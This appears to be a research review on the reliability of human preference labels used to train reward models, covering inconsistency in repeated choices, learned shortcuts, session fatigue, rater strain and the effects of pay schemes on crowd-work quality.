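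The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how consistently people choose, so it would wrongly give the first pair a much larger gap. Consistency depends partly on how easy a difference is to see. If two chatbot answers were identical except for one typo, nearly everyone would choose the clean one, and the reward model could learn that the typo matters a great deal.

Indifference may also be less easily broken than this argument assumes. In standard models, the smallest improvement to one option breaks a tie. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) discusses models in which indifference is "thick", so that people remain indifferent until the difference is large enough. That could explain why a gap of seven tokens left students undecided. It doesn't by itself explain why a gap of half a token didn't leave them undecided, but in that pair one gamble was at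 least as good however the die landed, so students could choose it without making any trade-offs.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2025) tested indifference more directly by having 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from each of 15 sets of two to four gambles five times. If someone sometimes chose A and sometimes B, the researchers counted the two as tied. They then checked whether all 75 of each person's decisions fitted a single ranking. The decisions of 34 people fitted one without ties, and those of another 46 fitted one when ties were allowed. The decisions of the other 228 people (74%) fitted no single ranking, even with ties.

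So indifference alone can explain all the choices of about one person in seven. It probably contributes to many more people's reversals, because the test is strict. A single slip can create a false tie that contradicts the person's other choices.

Participants could also decline to choose, which cost them 50 cents or pence if the computer later drew that set for payment. They declined most often when the set was two gambles with awkward probabilities and the same average payout, and twenty people declined that pair all five times. In total, there were 98 refusals in the first round and 97 in the last. Some comparisons seem to stay difficult however often people see them, but a labelling form without a tie option still forces a choice.

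### What practice changes

In Hey's experiment, 53 people chose between the same 100 pairs of gambles in five sessions on different days. Some people's choices became less noisy over the sessions, while others' stayed very noisy. A labelling project's average repeat agreement could similarly rise because half the labellers have become very consistent while the rest haven't changed.

Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people's choices clearly improved on average, although nobody gave them feedback between rounds. The share of people whose choices fitted a strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the fifth. The number who chose a gamble that was plainly worse than another on offer fell from 21 to 9, and the average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

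The researchers also asked people who had chosen differently in the first and last rounds which gamble they now preferred. These people named the later choice 71% of the time and the earlier one 25.5%, and said they didn't know 3.5% of the time. This fits the idea that people had discovered what they wanted. But they had made the later choice only minutes before, so they may have remembered it.

*Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* (2023) also found in an experiment that choices became less noisy with repetition. It concludes that people's attitudes to risk can be measured more accurately after they have had some practice. Greater consistency is not enough to show this, because people can also become consistent by finding an easier way to choose.

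The gambles in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment make this hard to rule out. A participant could look only at each gamble's chance of paying nothing and pick the lowest. This rule settles 13 of the 15 sets, and the resulting choices fit a strict ranking. If the participant also has a fixed habit for the two remaining pairs, such as taking the larger top prize, they will pass every test of rationality in the experiment. The fall in decision times fits such a shortcut as well as it fits learning. The abstract of a December 2025 revision, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, uses the word "converged" where the earlier abstract used "learned".

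Seeing the results of a choice may teach people more than repetition alone. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe a small experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which 26 people saw their chosen gamble played out after each decision and 26 did not. Choices became more consistent with the standard theory of rational choice only in the group that saw the outcomes. Labellers normally don't find out what happens when someone uses the response they preferred.

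Practice doesn't reliably change what people choose, even with feedback. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave 97 students 24 practice rounds with real dice and compared four ways of measuring attitudes to risk. The typical choice shifted under only one of the four, and the evidence for that shift was borderline.

### More consistent, but no better

Spicer and colleagues studied both what people chose and how consistently they chose it. They began with a possible flaw in earlier experiments. Researchers usually shuffle the questions in each round, so a participant may see the same gamble after a favorable one in the first round and after an unfavorable one in the second. If the previous question affects the next choice, the shuffling causes some of the reversals.

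In the first experiment, each person made the same 50 choices between gambles four times. Rounds one and three presented the choices in one order, and rounds two and four in another. Three of the 50 pairs had a clearly better gamble, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 166 participants for choosing the worse one too often. In the second experiment, 28 people made a different set of choices 12 times, in three sessions within a week. The researchers varied whether rounds with the same order were next to each other or further apart. In both experiments, participants played out one randomly chosen gamble for money at the end.

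Matching the order of the questions made no difference. The data favoured "no effect" by about 100 to one in the first experiment and 200 to one in the second. For gambles, the reversals seem to come from the person choosing rather than from the neighbouring questions. Labelling may differ, because several pairs in a row can contain the same chatbot answer.

In both experiments, people became more consistent with experience. Most of the increase came after the opening round in the first experiment, but it continued throughout the second. People were also more consistent when the two showings of a question were closer together.

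To find out what they were becoming consistent about, the researchers compared the choices with several rules. One was expected value, the average payout of a gamble, which weights each amount by its probability. Take this pair from the first experiment:

- **Gamble A:** a 37.5% chance of £1 and a 62.5% chance of £5
- **Gamble B:** a 12.5% chance of £1 and an 87.5% chance of £3

A is worth £3.50 on average (0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 5) and B is worth £2.75, so someone who follows expected value chooses A. Someone who just avoids the gamble with the higher chance of the worst amount chooses B, and needs to read only two of the numbers to do so.

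In the first experiment, the share of choices that followed expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per round, and the share that followed the simple rule rose by about 2.2 points. In the second, agreement with expected value didn't change significantly, and participants chose the gamble with the better worst outcome more often, but only by about 0.3 points per round. Participants answered faster over time in both experiments.

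A cautious person may sensibly choose B, giving up some average payout for safety. Spicer and colleagues allowed for this by estimating each person's attitude to risk. They found no reliable improvement in how well choices matched that attitude over the whole of either experiment, but there was some improvement between the first two rounds of the first experiment. People may have learned something useful early on and then stopped.

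The strongest sign that later choices were worse is that, in pairs where one gamble was clearly better, people in the second experiment picked the worse one more often as the rounds went by, even while their other choices became more consistent. One of these pairs was a guaranteed £400 against a guaranteed £770 (participants received 1.5% of the stated amounts). In the full list of gambles, the £770 option also includes a 0% chance of £20, and the £400 option a 0% chance of £320. If those amounts appeared on the screen, a person who compared only the lowest amounts would have taken the £400. The researchers don't propose this explanation and say it is unclear which rule people were using.

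The evidence for shortcuts is only suggestive. The changes were small, the second experiment had only 28 people and two such pairs, and the researchers tested so many rules that some would probably have shown an increase by chance. The simple rule that became more common in the first experiment didn't in the second, where two other rules did. One of them, picking the gamble with the better worst outcome, is similarly cautious, but the other, picking the gamble with more above-average amounts, is not. Tiredness could also have led people to use easier rules, and the experiments had no group that made as many choices without repeats to test for this.

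### Telling learning from a shortcut

A developer who sees repeat agreement rise during a project can't tell whether labellers are learning the guidelines or settling into a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. The developer should first check that the interval between the two showings of each question has stayed the same, because a shorter interval would probably raise repeat agreement on its own.

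New pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can distinguish between the two explanations. If the shortcut is to choose the longer answer, the shorter answer in these pairs should be clearly better under the guidelines, such as a short letter that mentions the broken boiler paired with a long one that omits it. The labeller should also judge similarly difficult pairs in which the longer answer is better. The pairs have to be new because the labeller may remember the earlier choice.

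Suppose a labeller uses the shortcut on a share s of pairs, guesses on a share g, and judges the rest with care, getting a share c of those right. Then

accuracy where the shortcut is right = s + g/2 + (1 − s − g)c

accuracy where the shortcut is wrong = g/2 + (1 − s − g)c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s, so the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair measures how much the labeller relies on the shortcut, regardless of their skill or how often they guess.

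The table follows an invented labeller. In their ordinary work, the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs and worse in the other 20%. At the start they use the shortcut on 10% of pairs, guess on 20%, and get 90% of the rest right. They might then learn the guidelines, judge every pair with care, and get 95% right. Or they might start using the shortcut on 80% of pairs and judge the rest as accurately as before.

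| | Accuracy where longer is better | Accuracy where longer is worse | Accuracy on ordinary work | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 83% | 73% | 81% | 70% |
| After learning the guidelines | 95% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| After settling into the shortcut | 98% | 18% | 82% | 91% |

Repeat agreement rises from 70% to 91% whether the labeller has learned the guidelines or has started choosing the longer answer. Golden questions (items with a known answer that a developer mixes in without telling the labeller) may not reveal the difference either. If the developer picks obvious cases in which the better answer is also longer, the labeller who chooses by length gets 98% right and looks slightly better than the one who has learned the guidelines.

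The test only finds shortcuts that the developer has thought of. To look for others, they could fit a simple statistical model to each labeller's early and late choices, using features such as length, position on the screen and the number of bullet points. A feature that gains a lot of weight over time is a candidate for the next set of test pairs. The gain doesn't prove that the labeller is taking a shortcut, because guidelines that put factual accuracy first should also make labellers rely on fewer features. The more consistent participants in the kidney experiments came to use fewer facts about the patients, but they had no guidelines on which facts to use.

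Matters of taste have no right answer to check labels against, so the closest substitute is probably the labeller's own considered view. Late in the project, the developer could give labellers some new pairs at the usual pace, then show them the same pairs some days later, with paid time to read both answers closely and write down what is good and bad about each. If a labeller's quick choices favour longer answers much more than the slow ones do, the labeller has probably started using length as a shortcut.

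## Boredom and fatigue in long labelling sessions

Boredom or fatigue may also lead labellers to start choosing answers by length. A bored labeller can still do the task well but isn't engaged enough to read the next two answers properly. A tired labeller is less able to do the task after a period of effort, and may miss a mistake even when trying to find one. Practice counters both, at least at first, because labellers learn what to look for.

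The definitions suggest different effects over a session:

| | Speed | Errors | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Faster, with occasional long pauses | More, even on easy pairs | Shortcuts, or the same button many times in a row |
| Fatigue | Slower while the labeller keeps trying, faster once they cut corners | More, especially on hard pairs | Shortcuts, mainly late in a session |
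| Practice | Faster | Fewer, unless the labeller has learned a shortcut | Similar pairs get similar labels |

Boredom, fatigue and practice can all make labellers faster, so speed alone is weak evidence of any one of them. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites several crowd-work studies in which the time per label fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. A developer would have been wrong to treat those workers' speed as a sign of boredom.

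A better way to tell boredom from fatigue would be to change something in the middle of a session. If a labeller's accuracy jumps as soon as a bonus or a new kind of task appears, they were probably bored, since a tired person should need rest. But tired people can often improve for a few minutes without rest, and rest relieves boredom too. In *Not bored yet*, a study of long surveys, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) treat boredom and fatigue as one because they affect people's answers so similarly.

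### Monitoring tasks

People who watch for rare events, such as a warning light on a control panel, tend to miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The same may happen to labellers who check chatbot answers for factual errors, when errors are rare. After reading fifty accurate answers about treaties, a labeller may skim the next one and miss a wrong date. But the decline may be smaller in labelling, because labellers have to make a choice about every pair and new text may hold their attention better than a panel on which nothing happens.

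Radiologists also search for rare problems. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. They may have become worse at telling healthy images from cancerous ones, or just more willing to flag an image as suspicious, which could also have helped them catch more cancers.

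Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The drafts generally matched the final versions less closely as the day went on. The match improved for a while around midday, possibly because of lunch breaks, but less so towards the end of the week. Similarity to the final version is only a rough guide to a draft's accuracy, though, and harder cases may arrive later in the day.

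Mou and colleagues also examined a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. The workers' average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen of them were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred photographs than on the first, and nine of those had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker's accuracy fell to about 15% for some 20 photographs and then recovered, yet that worker passed nine of the ten checks. There was only one check for every 20 photographs, so a lapse of that length can easily go unnoticed.

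Eighteen workers are 0.7% of the total, and a few of them probably declined that much by chance. Mou and colleagues picked them out because they got worse and didn't count the workers who improved by as much, so the figure can't show whether workers declined on average. It does suggest that large declines are rare in a session of 200 quick, easy items.

### Choice surveys

Economists have looked for fatigue in discrete choice surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between options such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. They estimate how random the choices are at each point in the sequence. With two options, the chance of choosing A in the t-th task is

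P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_t(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options and α_t is the "scale". This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap multiplied by α_t. The first task has a scale of 1. An option that would win 80% of the time in that task would win 67% of the time at a scale of 0.5 and 94% at a scale of 2. Boredom and fatigue should therefore lower the scale, while learning should raise it.

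In 1994 Bradley and Daly found that the scale fell during a survey of up to 16 choices, and researchers have often cited this as a reason to keep surveys short. Daly, Hess and Hensher later found no consistent fall in five transport surveys from four countries, which gave each person 8 to 16 choices in random order. In three samples from a survey about toll roads in Atlanta, the scale at the eighth choice, which was the last, was 1.00, 1.17 and 1.23. Among commuters in Sydney, it was 1.34 at the 16th choice, though that rise wasn't statistically significant.

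In one group of Danish travellers, the scale fell to 0.35 at the second choice. Hess and colleagues traced this apparent sign of severe fatigue to the first choice, where so many people picked the left-hand option that their answers were easy to predict. A high scale, like high repeat agreement, can come from a habit unrelated to the merits of the options.

Studies have found some signs of fatigue in longer surveys. Hess and colleagues review one study in which learning gave way to fatigue after six choices, and another in which this happened after nine. In a third, with 96 choices, the scale (which is higher when choices are less random) also rose and then fell. But *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports that people recruited online made as many as 30 choices with only a limited increase in careless answering.

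The setting may affect fatigue as much as the number of choices does. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed some people by post and others online about high-speed internet service. The online answers got worse as the survey went on, while the postal answers stayed consistent. Being able to put a paper form down and return to it later may have helped, but the two samples may also have differed in other ways.

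Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly found fatigue because their survey kept reusing options. It drew each person's pairs from only nine options and continued until the answers implied a full ranking. Preference labelling often also reuses options. When a labeller compares four answers to one prompt in all six possible pairs, each answer comes up three times, so the labeller may get bored sooner than someone whose options are always new.

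Most of these surveys are also much shorter than a labelling project, and their options are often just a travel time and a price. They are good evidence that people can make one or two dozen simple choices without getting careless, but weak evidence about how carefully someone will judge their 300th pair of long chatbot answers.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students through a labelling project of about ten weeks. The students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round of 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500, each working at their own pace. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

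The students also began to give the same label more times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Two students produced more runs of five or longer, mainly from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were labelling without much thought.

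Some runs occur by chance, however. If the tweets come in random order and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the three labels, then

average run length = 1 / (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²)

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels with those shares came in random order, runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets. Runs in the training round were shorter, but the round was too small to distinguish them from this average. Later runs were slightly longer than chance would predict. Longer runs don't necessarily mean that students had stopped reading, because a student who read every tweet but started labelling 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85.

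The biggest changes in speed and agreement came at different times. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, with the biggest drop between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98. When the first and last labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline tweets similarly. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If so, agreement in the early batches was artificially high,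 and it later fell partly because the students began judging tweets independently.

Two of the later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at the university. Because the project had three labellers and no random assignment, it can't separate the effects of boredom from those of exam pressure or a change in how often the students worked together.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a stronger check for drift. Two people marked which passages from research papers they found annoying. The passages appeared in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. For the most recent papers, one person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely cause. The second batch came after an analysis of the first, and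 knowing the results may have changed that person's judgement.

### Preference labels over a session

No published study seems to track the quality of preference labels for language models by their position in a session. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) comes closest. Fifteen professional labellers, in three groups of five, compared AI answers. One group picked the better answer, another used a five-point scale, and the third moved sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third.

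These figures are hard to use because Du doesn't explain how the decline in quality was measured. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.08 an hour would add up to nearly two-thirds of the scale over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. With only five people in each group, one person who tired quickly could also explain much of the difference between the methods. The result is weak evidence that quality falls during a session, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

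Some projects take precautions against fatigue without measuring it. *SIPO* (2025), a project on training image generators, let labellers take breaks during 200 comparisons, discarded responses from anyone who picked the same side nearly every time, and shuffled the comparisons separately for each group of labellers. If everyone in a group sees the same order, though, only tired labellers judge the last pairs. Shuffling the order for each person would spread the tired labellers' votes over all the pairs.

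### When strained labellers shift together

Spreading out votes from tired labellers helps only if their errors cancel out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that the errors may not, though their hypothesis is more about psychological strain than boredom. They suggest that labellers who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide may start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and leave practical advice until later.

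Suppose labellers make a share f of the labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. If unstrained labellers choose it with probability p₀, the share of all labels in its favour is

p₀ + fδ

If strain affects 20% of the labels and makes those labels 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer, the overall shift is 3 points, and an even split becomes 53/47. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the 53/47 split. Labels chosen at random are less harmful because they leave the better answer ahead.

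Labellers who share an employer and a schedule may also be under strain at the same time. If N labellers work in groups of n, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, their labels are only as informative as those of

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 are worth about 48. The correlation makes any estimate less certain but doesn't change the average shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 0.1 for illustration, and say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference labellers.

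The evidence for this kind of shift is indirect. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material, and there is little public evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets was skewed in one direction, so the errors of unreliable labellers don't always cancel out. But they didn't link this to strain or to time spent working.

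Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose auditing finished models with 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. The audit would measure features such as how early comfort and advice appear in an answer. Finding that a model is especially comforting when users are distressed wouldn't show that strained labellers were the cause, because a company may have trained the model to respond that way on purpose.

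A direct test needs each labeller's choices in time order and a record of the distressing material they had already seen. If the hypothesis is right, their preference for unconditional comfort should grow as they see more of it. To show that exposure is the cause, a developer could randomly assign labellers to distressing or neutral prompts for a few weeks, with support, and then have everyone judge the same new pairs.

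Boredom could also shift labellers' choices in the same direction. If most bored labellers choose the longer answer by default, their errors will add up instead of cancelling, even if none of them is distressed.

### Breaks and changes of task

Rest should help a tired labeller, but a bored one may benefit just as much from a different task. The trainee radiologists' recovery around midday fits the idea that rest helps. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that project managers check run lengths between batches, and hold a discussion or call a rest break if the average exceeds, for example, 1.8. They didn't test this rule. Managers should calculate the threshold for each project, because the normal average, which is 1.6 in this data, depends on the mix of labels.

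Varying the work also has a drawback. In several of the choice surveys, people chose more randomly at the start than later on, so a labeller who switches projects every half hour may spend much of the day relearning guidelines. To test whether rest or a change of task works better, a developer could randomly assign labellers to continue without a pause, rest for ten minutes, or spend ten minutes on another task, and then have them all judge the same new pairs with known answers.

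### What developers can record

Labelling software can log four things cheaply:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Position of each pair in the session | Whether early and late labels differ, if each person gets a random order | Whether boredom or fatigue caused the difference |
| Time on each pair | That someone chose too quickly to have read both answers | Whether a slow labeller was reading or had left the desk |
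| Run length | That someone keeps pressing the same button | Random clicking, or a shortcut such as picking the longer answer |
| Breaks | Whether labels improve after a rest | Whether the rest caused the improvement, if labellers choose when to stop |

Time spent on each pair is most useful for setting a minimum, below which a labeller can't have read both answers. At 250 words a minute, two 250-word answers take two minutes to read, so ten seconds is too short. A choice made that quickly may still be right, because the first line of one answer may have contained an obvious mistake.

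Run length is easy to misread when the software shuffles which answer appears on the left. A careful labeller will then pick the left-hand answer about half the time, and runs will average two. In 200 comparisons, they will produce about six runs of five or more by chance, and about one session in six will contain a run of at least ten. Someone who flips a coin for every pair will produce runs of similar lengths, so run length can't detect the kind of carelessness that the attention model describes.

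If some pairs have an obvious right answer, the most useful thing to record is each label's position in the session. Suppose labellers attend to 90% of pairs in the first half of a session and 70% in the second, and guess on the rest. Their accuracy on the obvious pairs would fall from 95% to 85%. A developer would need about 140 obvious pairs from each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that drop. If each labeller saw ten per half, at least 14 labellers would have to complete a session. A developer could therefore find out fairly quickly whether its labellers decline on average, but would need many sessions from each one to identify which of them do.

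## How pay affects the work of crowd workers and contractors

If labels get worse over a session, a developer can shorten the session or change how labellers are paid. Pay involves three separate choices: how much labellers earn, whether they are paid by the hour, item or batch of items, and whether any of the pay depends on quality. For someone who makes ten comparisons an hour, switching from $30 an hour to $3 per comparison changes the unit of payment but not the amount.

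Most of the experiments below took place on crowd-work platforms, especially Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small fees. The tasks had right answers, such as finding typos, so we can only infer how the results apply to preference labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used preference labels. People on Prolific compared chatbot answers and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got every golden question right. The paper relates their scores on the golden questions to the quality of their other labels. This helps developers find good labellers, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anybody more careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to analyse bonus contracts for preference labellers.

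### More money for the same work

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran the best-known experiment on how the amount of pay affects crowd work. They offered people on Mechanical Turk between 1 and 10 cents per task and let them do as many as they liked. People who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better, as Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) recount in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. When asked afterwards what the work was worth, people named somewhat more than they had received, and those who were paid more named higher sums. They seem to have used the fee to judge what the work was worth, so a higher fee didn't make them feel well paid.

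Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They planted 20 typos in an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 workers to proofread it for an advertised fee of 50 cents. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only 50 cents.

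Ho and colleagues suggest that the extra dollar helped because fixed fees on Mechanical Turk aren't guaranteed. If a client rejects poor work, the worker loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised some workers their 50 cents for finding a single typo, and put one within the first few lines. Among workers who weren't offered the extra dollar, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. The fear of rejection therefore produced about as much effort as the dollar did, and a higher fee may work partly by giving people more to lose.

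The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the direction they predicted. The gain from the extra dollar would be borderline significant under the more common two-sided test. But a higher fee also improved results in their later spot-the-difference experiment, so luck is a less likely explanation. Workers in earlier studies may have had less reason to worry about rejection, because their tasks were easy or came with clearer instructions.

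*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cites several other studies in which higher pay improved workers' behaviour when the client could check whether their work was correct. A labeller who judges the tone of two letters has less reason to fear being caught in a mistake, since nobody can prove the choice wrong.

People may respond more to a change in pay than to its level. Yin and colleagues gave each worker two tasks of the same kind in a row, with a separate bonus for each. Some workers alternately clicked two buttons for three minutes, and others looked for five differences between two pictures. The bonus for doing well was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, on top of a base fee of 1 cent.

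The size of the bonus made no detectable difference to people's results or to the time they spent on the pictures when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Between the first pair of pictures and the second, the scores of people whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 fell by 0.62 differences more than the scores of people who were offered 4 cents both times. The scores of people whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 0.30 differences relative to the same group.

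A company that cuts its contractors' rates halfway through a project might therefore get worse labels than if it had paid the lower rate from the start, but the evidence is thin. Halving the bonus from 8 cents to 4 had no detectable effect; only cuts of three-quarters or more did. Yin and colleagues also excluded the roughly one worker in five who couldn't say afterwards how the second bonus compared with the first, so the results cover only workers who noticed how their bonus had changed.

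Ho and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues that is closer to contract work, with a job of about three hours on the freelance site oDesk. People who accepted $3 an hour and then learned that they would get $4 did better work than people who were offered $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect of surprise in tasks that took nine minutes on average and didn't find it. Goodwill may matter more in longer jobs.

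Pay also affects who takes the work. Researchers usually try to remove this effect. In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues did so by revealing the extra pay only after workers had accepted. Their results therefore leave out what may be the main benefit of advertising a higher rate for expert labelling. A doctor who wouldn't check medical answers for $20 an hour might do it for $150.

### Paying by the hour, by the item or by the batch

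A labeller paid $3 per comparison earns $30 an hour by taking six minutes to read both answers properly, or $90 an hour by skimming them in two. On an hourly wage, the labeller would earn the same either way. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that paying per task, as is usual on Mechanical Turk, encourages efficiency but risks rushed work, and gives hourly pay as the alternative.

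*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues) measured how much difference the unit of pay makes. The researchers asked 356 people on Mechanical Turk to examine graphs of stars' brightness and mark the small dips that appear when a planet passes in front of its star. Some of the dips were simulated, so the researchers knew where they were. They randomly assigned each person to one of three pay schemes and set the rates so that everyone would earn about $4.80 an hour. The costs in the last row follow from the rates and the average speeds.

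| | 3.31 cents per graph | 1.97 cents per mark | 8 cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Time per graph | 21 seconds | 28 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Marks per graph | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Share of dips found | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Cost per graph | 3.3 cents | 3.7 cents | 4.6 cents |

People paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than people paid per graph. They found more of the dips and made fewer false marks, but they were idle 15% of the time, compared with 10% for people paid per graph.

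Workers paid per minute cost 40% more per graph than workers paid per graph. For the same money, a developer could buy 140 checks at the per-graph rate instead of 100 at the per-minute rate, and use the extra checks to outvote random slips, though not mistakes that hurried workers share. However, the workers paid per graph found the smallest share of the dips that were hardest to see.

Paying people for each mark led them to mark more dips, and a larger share of their marks were wrong. A developer who paid labellers for each error they reported in a chatbot's answer could likewise expect more false reports, especially where it is debatable whether something is an error.

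Even so, workers paid per graph didn't rush as much as they could have. They spent 21 seconds on each graph on average, although the software let them move on after five and they could have earned money faster by doing so. Piece rates can also work well when an employer makes careless work unprofitable. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of a company that installed car windscreens. The company became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to payment per windscreen, under a policy that discouraged shoddy work. This may be harder to achieve with preference labels because careless labels, unlike badly fitted windscreens, are usually never returned for correction.

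Mason and Watts also tested a quota, under which people earned money only after finishing a bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. In labelling, a quota might mean paying $30 for ten comparisons and nothing for fewer. This gives people a reason to finish the batch, but they can still earn more by rushing through it unless somebody checks the labels before paying.

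### When a bonus for quality helps

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies where people make decisions with AI help, distinguishes between bonuses for performance, for completing the work and those given at random. Only a performance bonus pays people more for careful work than for careless work.

In their proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers an extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. These workers also found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. Because many of them missed the target, they cost 97 cents each on average, compared with $1.50 for workers with the guaranteed dollar.

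The researchers then tried a $1 performance bonus on three other tasks. They also checked whether, among people without a bonus, those who spent longer on each task did it better.

| Task | Result of each extra minute | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical | 0.17 more pairs right | More pairs right than with any other form of pay |
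| Transcribing handwriting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The bonus helped only on the two tasks where slower workers did better. For handwriting, people without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. For speech, they got only 75.4% right, but a bonus with a target of 80%, 85% or 90% of the words didn't help either, probably because people were already hearing the clips as well as they could.

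Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better. The trial is cheap, but its results can be misleading because conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, in which case making everyone else slow down wouldn't help much. In preference labelling, the trial also needs pairs where the better answer is known, and results may differ between pairs that test instruction-following and pairs that test medical knowledge.

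The size of the bonus mattered up to a point. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus did little or nothing. Across all the amounts tested, an extra dollar was associated with workers finding 1.4 more typos, but most of the benefit came before the bonus reached its largest size. Ho and colleagues use these results to explain why two earlier studies found no effect. Shaw, Horton and Chen offered bonuses of only 3 cents on a base fee of 30. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, even the smallest bonus was four times the base fee, and every worker could earn one. That experiment found that 32 cents was no better than 4, but it could not test whether 4 cents was better than nothing.

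The difficulty of the target mattered less. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the typos that others found had similar effects, while a bonus for finding all of them produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. The wording of the target had a surprisingly large effect. Workers who had to find "25% of the typos found by other workers" found 1.9 more than workers who had to find at least five, although 25% of the 20 typos is also five. Workers given the percentage didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed higher to be safe. A labeller who knows the exact pass mark could similarly do just enough to reach it.

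Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. Only two improved the work, and both tied pay to other workers' answers. One reduced workers' pay when they disagreed with others, and the other rewarded them for predicting what others would say. With so many schemes tested, one could easily have done better by chance.

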